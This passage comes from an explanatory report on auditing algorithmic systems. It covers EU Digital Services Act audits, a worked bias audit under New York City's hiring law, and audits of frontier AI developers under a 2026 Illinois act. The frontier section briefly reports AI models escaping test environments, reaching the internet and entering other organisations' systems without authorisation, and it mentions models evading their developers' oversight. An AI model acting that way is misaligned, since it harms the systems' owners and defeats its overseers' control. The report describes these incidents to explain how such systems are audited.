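Solarova and colleagues have not run this test, and its final step needs more work. With only a few accounts in each set, even a large difference between adults and minors could fail to reach significance, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the platform. The test could also clear a platform that is breaking the rule. Suppose 40% of the ads shown to adults match their interests, compared with 15% for minors. The minors see significantly fewer, so the platform passes. But if accounts with no history see matching ads only 5% of the time, the platform is probably still profiling the minors to some extent.

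A third set of accounts, with no viewing history, would provide that baseline. The auditor would also have to allow for ads that match the video on screen rather than the user, since a platform can show a make-up ad next to a make-up video without profiling anyone. And because the simulated minors state their real ages, the test would miss children who lie about theirs. To cover them, some accounts could claim to be 19 and behave like 13-year-olds, though making that behaviour realistic would be hard.

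The authors acknowledge several general weaknesses in simulated-user tests. Auditors must build separate software for each platform and adapt it to each question. Simulated users behave less naturally than real ones, small choices such as the length of a session can change the result, and other researchers have had trouble repeating published tests. Simulated users also cannot find out whether a company trains its moderators or stores data securely. The authors therefore want such tests to supplement conventional audits rather than replace them.

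### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The second round, published in late 2025, looked better for the platforms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 platforms and search engines. Among the individual duties on which auditors gave a conclusion, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Nineteen of the 23 still received a negative conclusion overall, because failing on a few duties is usually enough.

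The rules on recommender systems saw one of the largest improvements in audit results. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on them were negative, depending on the rule, and in the second none were. The platforms may have improved. KPMG reports that they now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, though often without enough detail on how much each one counts. But the auditors may also have become easier to satisfy, and the percentages are consistent with either explanation. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it isn't disinterested, but it acknowledges that many reports still failed to explain consistently how the auditor had tested each duty.

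Individual results changed sharply between rounds. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of them, although KPMG's method exaggerates such changes because it applies Wikipedia's result for a whole article of the law to every duty within it. X replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. X had no negative conclusions on individual duties in the second round.

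The reports also describe systems as they were months earlier. According to Google, EY finished its second audits of the company's services on 27 August 2025, and they covered the year to 31 May. When the platforms published their reports in late November, the latest evidence on compliance was about six months old.

The third round, published in late 2026, has a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes the additions, including an EU code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that signed it and new rules on giving researchers access to data. In July 2025, the Commission also issued guidelines stating that asking users their age is no longer enough to protect minors. The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor who still accepts stated age as sufficient will now have to explain why. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act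 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe a public library they built to make the reports easier to compare, which lets an AI assistant search them and cite the relevant pages.

Auditors will soon have to apply these methods to a chatbot. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The deadline for meeting the extra duties is the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If earlier designations are a guide, the first audit report should appear in 2027. Simulated users may suit a chatbot quite well, since an auditor can use them to send it thousands of questions.

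### Which form to buy

The strongest argument for attestation is that a company knows its own system and has records that no outsider could recreate. A platform's files show how quickly it answered last year's complaints, for example, and the auditor's job is to check that the company counted correctly. An auditor can also check 80 duties this way in a few months, but could hardly build 80 new experiments. Attestation is a good choice when the company has already run a competent test of the right thing and readers mainly need to know whether they can trust the figures.

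The best reason to run new tests is that the company's own tests may leave out awkward questions, either deliberately or because the company didn't think of them. A buyer should pay for new tests when the harm depends on how a live system treats people, when the company has an obvious reason to prefer a flattering test, or when the buyer will use the system differently from the people it was tested on. Each new test needs a narrow question, because an auditor with a fixed budget can answer only a few questions well.

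Many buyers would do best to combine the two. The hospital group could ask the vendor for an audited report of the CV tool's selection rates, then pay an auditor to run the hospital's own past nursing applications through the version it plans to buy. It should read the vendor's test plan before deciding how much new testing to commission. If the vendor tested only applications for office jobs, paying to recheck its calculations would waste the hospital's money.

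## A worked bias audit of a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The rules specify the calculations, which are simple enough to follow with a calculator.

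### Which tools and employers the law covers

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool produces a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. A computer must also have at least partly determined which inputs matter and how much. Software that only transcribes an interview isn't covered.

The employer must also use the output in one of three ways:

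- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It lets the output overrule other conclusions, including a person's. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, recruiters choose ten people to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

Two employers can therefore buy the same CV tool and have different duties. An employer that rejects everybody who scores under 70 needs an audit, while one that gives equal weight to the score, a skills test and a recruiter's rating does not.

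The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a New York City office, and to fully remote jobs attached to one. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, so an employer can use an unaudited tool to search a CV database and decide whom to invite to apply.

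### The auditor, the published results and the fines

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but the employer is responsible for making sure one has taken place.

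The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rates and impact ratios for each group on the jobs section of its website. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown, and when it started using the tool. The employer must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

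The law sets modest fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *NYC Local Law 144*). *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. It also notes that the law doesn't specify whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting, so nobody knows what breaking it would cost.

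Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result. The employer can publish the result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose an employer in Manhattan uses the CV tool to decide whom to interview, and 400 men and 300 women apply. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate.

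| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |

Women are two-thirds as likely as men to get an interview, a ratio of about 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, intentionally or not. The guideline is not the legal definition of discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 uses the same formula but sets no pass mark, so this ratio does not mean the tool failed its audit.

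The auditor repeats the calculation for seven ethnic categories, and then for the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity. The combinations can reveal gaps that the simpler comparisons miss. In an example in the city's rule, women's impact ratio is 0.98, but the ratio for Black men is 0.81 relative to white men, the combination with the highest selection rate.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

The impact ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. The auditor can calculate a two-proportion z-score to check whether chance could explain the gap between men and women. This score is the gap divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance.

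The tool advanced 180 of the 700 applicants, or 25.7%. If its true rate were the same for both sexes, the typical chance variation in the gap would be:

√(0.257 × 0.743 × (1/400 + 1/300)) = 0.0334

The observed gap is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the z-score is 0.10 ÷ 0.0334, or about 3.0. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about three times in 1,000. Statisticians usually call a result significant when the z-score is above about 2.

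If only a tenth as many people had applied, and the tool had advanced 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but the z-score would fall to 0.95. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Advancing two more women would have raised the ratio to 0.89. The smaller audit wouldn't show that the tool is unbiased, because it has too few applicants to distinguish bias from chance.

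With very large samples, even a small gap can produce a high z-score. If a tool advances 30% of 40,000 men and 29% of 40,000 women, the z-score is 3.1, about the same as in the first example, but the impact ratio is 0.97. The gap is almost certainly real but small. A reader needs both figures, but the city requires only the ratio.

### How pooled data can mislead

An employer doesn't have to be audited on its own records alone. The rule allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which helps when each has few applicants. Pooling hid the gap in the earlier example of hospitals and banks, but it can also reverse one:

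| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 140 of 500 (28%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 1.39 |

Women do worse than men at both employers but much better in the pooled figures. This happens because employer A advances a far larger share of its applicants, and most of the women applied there. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled audit would give women an impact ratio of 1.00 and men 0.72, and a reader might conclude that the tool is biased against men.

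The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing men and women within each employer first. If women had advanced at the men's rate at each employer, 240 would have advanced at A and 20 at B, for a total of 260. The actual total was 195, or 75% of that. The simplest safeguard is to publish each employer's figures separately as well.

The city's rule lets an employer rely on a pooled audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the other employers to have been hiring for similar jobs. A hospital could therefore post an audit based almost entirely on people who applied for jobs at banks.

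In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its posted audit included. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. That may be legal, but it means applicants to JetBlue can't learn much about the company from its report.

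### Choices that change the result

Many applicants don't state their sex or ethnicity. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% reported missing information for at least some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor has to report how many applicants have missing information but can leave them out of the calculations.

The researchers show how much this could matter by assuming that every unknown applicant belongs to one group. If *x* people are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

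- lowest: number selected ÷ (number of applicants + *x*)
- highest: (number selected + *x*) ÷ (number of applicants + *x*)

Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex applied to the Manhattan employer, bringing the total to 750 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 60 of 350, or 17%, and the impact ratio would be 0.57. If it advanced them all, the women's rate would be 110 of 350, or 31%, slightly above the men's. Without knowing the sex of these 50 applicants, an auditor could not be sure which sex the tool favored.

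Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and ethnicities as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

An auditor can narrow the range by finding out how many of the applicants of unknown sex the tool advanced, which the employer's records should show. If it advanced 13 of the 50, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's can't be higher than 0.85, even if some of the 50 are men. The researchers recommend that auditors publish both the range and the selection rate for people of unknown sex or ethnicity.

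The department forbids auditors from guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. If there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, such as invented CVs. The department hasn't defined "statistically significant" or set any standards for test data, but the published summary must explain where the test data came from and why the auditor used it.

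About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues examined relied on test data. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores don't depend on the tool, and with enough of them every group's impact ratio will be close to 1. Good test data would at least have to be run through the tool.

**Choice of period.** An employer can limit the audit to certain months or regions if the summary says so. Cen and Alur note that the law leaves such exclusions to the people doing the audit. Some of the 2024 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 report, so a newer audit may not use newer data.

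An auditor can leave a category that makes up less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but must justify this and still publish the number of applicants and their selection rate. Ratios for tiny groups can change sharply with one person's score. Another example in the city's rule has 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, which gives them a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. The auditor couldn't exclude this group because four people are 2.4% of 168.

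A percentage is a poor way to define "too small". At an employer with 100,000 applicants, a group of 1,900 falls below the threshold, although it is easily large enough for a reliable ratio. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios because the groups were below the threshold, mostly for Indigenous groups.

Since the formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, no impact ratio should exceed 1. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio did. Auditors generally seem to have disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for instance when the group with the highest rate was very small. Picking the highest of 14 rates also tends to pick a group whose rate is high partly by chance, which makes all the others look worse than they should.

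Some tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide how to use the scores. For these tools, the rule replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio in the same way.

But few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The published audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only people who score above 85, and 120 men and 60 women do, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.50.

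Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores. An employer that already knows its cut-off could also ask for the ratio at that score. The city's calculations are a minimum, so an auditor can add it.

### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover sex and ethnicity but not disability, age or pregnancy. According to Wright and colleagues, the first algorithmic hiring bias case that the EEOC settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York bias audit would not have detected that bias. Nearly all the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the categories the law requires.

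The audit also doesn't measure how well the tool chooses staff. A tool that assigned scores at random would be useless to the employer, but with enough applicants it would produce impact ratios close to 1. A ratio of 0.67 doesn't show whether the rejected women were as well qualified as the men who got interviews. An auditor might investigate that by comparing the scores with how well people later did in the job, but the comparison would be incomplete because the employer has no performance records for the people it turned away.

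The audit also doesn't cover who saw the advertisement, whether a blind applicant could complete the online assessment, or what recruiters did with the shortlist. The published figures don't show how the employer's human reviewers treat the same groups, so an applicant who sees a poor ratio and asks for a person to read the CV could get a more biased review.

Some auditors have also criticised the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic inclusiveness, the impact ratio and the reliability of data among the problems they encountered. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software to automate these audits, so they would presumably gain from broader requirements. However, independent researchers found much the same problems.

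Vendors tend to be less careful when they describe the results. One claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of the audit didn't appear to state how many applicants were in each group.

### How many employers published an audit?

To find out how the law was working, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added well-known internship providers and companies that had already published audits, removed those based too far from New York City, and chose 391 of the rest at random. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for a bias audit and a notice to applicants.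 The students did not apply for any jobs.

The researchers checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything, which turned up two more audits. The final count was as follows:

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
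| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The documents were also hard to find, sometimes in a page footer or among privacy notices, and the students often ran out of time. None of the audits explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

The sample isn't representative of the city's employers. Companies that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The study also took place less than five months after enforcement began. But Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024, although the law requires yearly audits for tools still in use.

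Most of the results that employers published were favourable. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. They suspect that employers with bad results kept them private. In related interviews, some New York auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

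An employer might reasonably fear a lawsuit based on a bad ratio more than a $1,500 fine. If so, the published audits make hiring tools in New York look fairer than they are.

Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits they examined contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Their result is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, which it seems to contradict, because they counted audits rather than individual ratios. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Their sample was also larger and more recent. All the low ratios involved ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

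### What a missing audit proves

It is tempting to conclude from the Cornell study that about 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know that. An employer with no visible audit might:

- not use a covered tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that the law doesn't apply to the way it uses its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it has chosen not to publish
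- have sent its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where applicants are unlikely to find them.

Some missing audits are violations and others are not, and an outsider usually can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that published an audit, but they don't know how many were required to. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published one. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish would be 93% if 15 of the 267 used covered tools, but 7% if 200 did.

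The main cause is that employers are free to decide how much weight a tool has. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* that employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. An applicant can't check whether they do, and a company's written policy may describe a recruiter as the decision-maker even if the recruiter accepts every recommendation within ten seconds.

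A missing audit can be a sign that the law had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used AI hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools, and no information about that is collected under the law.

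Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by covering any system that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They would also require employers to send their audits to a public repository. Either change would help, but the wider definition matters more because a repository can't show which employers should have submitted an audit.

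### Enforcement

The city has relied on complaints to enforce this law, which suits it badly. The department asks complainants to name the tool and describe the suspected violation, but an applicant whose employer has published nothing may not know that a tool was used. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

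In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

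The 17 cases show that the department overlooked problems that another public body could find. They are potential violations, so they don't provide the missing compliance rate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it benefits if employers expect a crackdown.

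Stricter enforcement has become more likely in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the AI strategy Levine presented in the autumn emphasises enforcing existing laws.

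None of this changes the law. The department's undated web page on the subject links to the 2021 law and the 2023 rule and lists no amendments. More investigators could catch employers that hide their use of a covered tool, but they can't penalise an employer for giving the score slightly too little weight for the law to apply. State legislators have proposed bills to close that gap. According to Fisher Phillips, the bills would also let applicants sue employers and tool vendors.

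## Auditing the developers of frontier AI models

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can cause harm well before a product reaches its first customer, whereas a hiring tool can't discriminate against anyone until an employer uses it. An auditor of a frontier developer therefore has to examine how the company tests, stores, uses and releases its models, as well as how the models behave.

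### Why the audit covers the company

Several incidents that frontier developers disclosed in 2026 happened during testing. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. An auditor who examined only the product on sale would have had no reason to check how these companies isolated their test environments.

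Developers also use new models internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes before release. The internal version may lack the filters that customers get and may have access to the company's own software. An auditor learns little about either risk by testing the public chatbot.

Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, including the filters on the public version.

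The auditor also has to find out how the company decides to release a model, because a well-designed test is of little use if the executive who wants to launch can ignore the result. The evidence of how these decisions are made is in committee minutes, emails and the dates on which people signed documents.

### Compliance and adequacy reviews

Most leading frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for, the results that would worry them and how they would respond. In a compliance review, auditors check whether the company followed its framework. In an adequacy review, they assess whether the framework would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it perfectly.

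Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least half of a set of simulated company networks. It tests its new model once on each of 40 networks, and the model gets into 17 of them (42.5%). The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

A compliance reviewer checks the logs, confirms the 17 successes and concludes that the company kept its promise. An adequacy reviewer fails the company on the same evidence. This reviewer would ask why the company set the threshold at half, since a criminal may need only one victim. Criminals can also try more than once. If the reviewer allows ten attempts on each network and the model gets into 29 (72.5%), the original test badly understated what the model can do. With only 40 networks, a measured rate of 42.5% is also compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 58%.

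Compliance reviews are easier than adequacy reviews because the framework supplies the criteria. In an adequacy review, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two competent reviewers could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test result.

The weakness of a compliance review is that it checks a company against promises the company wrote itself. A developer that promises ten demanding tests and misses one gets a worse report than a developer that promises two easy tests and runs both. Readers can judge the report better if they read the framework first.

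A compliance review is still useful because outsiders have few other ways to find out whether a company did what it promised. It can also reveal problems with the company's framework, such as a sentence so unclear that a competent reviewer can't tell whether the company obeyed it.

### What the Illinois act requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a review of this kind. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

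The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", those that exceed both 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The computing total includes fine-tuning and other material changes to an earlier model, and the revenue total includes affiliates' revenue. A small laboratory with a rich parent company could therefore need an audit.

The act deals only with catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

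- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition would probably exclude a chatbot that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations, no matter how many of them were harmed.

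**What the auditor assesses.** Every year, the auditor must assess whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces the risk, and reviews whether its measures are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
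- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering
- manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Section 10 also requires public reports on new models and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit in the act's text is narrower than the summaries by Cooley and by Levi et al., which both describe it as a check on compliance with the act. Other sections contain the duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, so an auditor could follow the act exactly without testing compliance with either duty.

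The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

This is mainly a compliance review. The developer has to explain how it sets its thresholds, but the act doesn't set any, and the company in the earlier example could satisfy the act with the same one-attempt test. The assessment of internal controls goes a little beyond compliance, because a control can exist and still be too weak to work. The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material" or specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so auditors will have to decide how much work is enough. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards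 and best practices", but the profession developed its standards for other subjects and has no settled way to test safeguards such as those meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons.

**Access.** The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents, restrict note-taking, and require it to read them on site. The act refers to "materials" and doesn't mention queries to the model or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but it would be safer to include them in the contract.

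The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm can therefore hire the technical knowledge it lacks. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

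The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The regulators can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer keep its redactions even then. Illinois also exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit reports and auditor's working papers that officials hold.

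The redactions could hide serious problems. If the auditor found that staff could copy a model's weights without anyone noticing, the developer would have a good security reason to remove the details. A reader might then see a gap under "cybersecurity" in the report but not know whether the problem was serious.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. Only the attorney general can sue. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer's lawyers have a reason to keep the promises in the framework modest.

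The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing statements that identify them and their owners. The duty to follow a framework starts on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor starts on that date or 90 days after a developer first crosses the thresholds, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the audit duty starts, which would let a developer find gaps before it has to publish them.

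### How other frontier rules compare

California and New York regulate many of the same companies and ask them for similar documents. According to Levi and colleagues and Cooley, the main differences are these:

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2028 | No | No |
| Computing threshold for a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same, plus more than $100 million in computing costs |
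| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | More than 50 | 100 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

A developer in California or New York can describe its own safety work to the state and the public without an outside check. The state can investigate, but only if it already suspects a problem.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for qualified independent evaluators to test them. A company is exempt if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched properly and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. At least once a year, signatories must also review whether their framework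 is adequate and whether they are following it. These are the two questions above, but the company can answer them itself and report to the Commission's AI Office.

The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of checks that the accord asks for at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

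1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

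Banks and other large companies have long organised their risk management in much the same way. The accord's third layer is in one respect more demanding than the Illinois audit, because a control can comply with a company's framework and still fail to work. But it is also looser, because an evaluator can run a test without reaching a conclusion against criteria, so a developer might satisfy the accord with something well short of an audit. The evaluator's findings go to the board, whereas an Illinois developer has to publish the findings of its audit.

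The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, the main consequence of skipping the external assessment would be embarrassment if people found out.

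Congress has a more formal proposal before it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July. The bill, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation", would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes the bill as bipartisan and quotes its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, who wants oversight to be in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Critics had complained that the White House was keeping its framework for evaluating models private. Secret criteria would be a problem for audits too, since readers couldn't tell what a pass meant. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

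A federal law could, in practice, replace much of the Illinois act. Illinois will let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that state officials have designated. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that required only transparency reports wouldn't qualify, but Congress could override the state law directly.

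### Planning a compliance review

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) say that before a review, a developer has to decide who will conduct it, what the reviewers may see, how they will assess compliance, when the review will happen, how much to publish and what to do about the findings. They sketch minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of each choice. They expect reviews to make companies more likely to follow their safety frameworks, but warn that reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation.

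A team that combines an accountancy firm with a specialist evaluator seems best for reviewing most frameworks, provided that one organisation takes responsibility for the conclusion. An accountancy firm knows how to test controls and keep proper records, but may not notice that a test of a model's cyber capabilities was far too easy. A specialist evaluator probably would notice, but may have little experience of checking whether a committee met or a safeguard operated all year. It may also have tested the same model for the developer, and would then be reviewing its own work.

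Public documents show what the company promised. Internal records show what it wrote down at the time, and interviews can explain why the two differ. Access to the model lets the reviewer repeat a test. A reviewer who sees only a file the company prepared for the review is in a weak position, because the company chose what went into it. Reviewers do better to ask for a list of every model that staff used during the year and then choose which ones to follow from training to release.

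**The controls.** Frameworks contain many sentences that nobody can check as they stand. Take this invented commitment:

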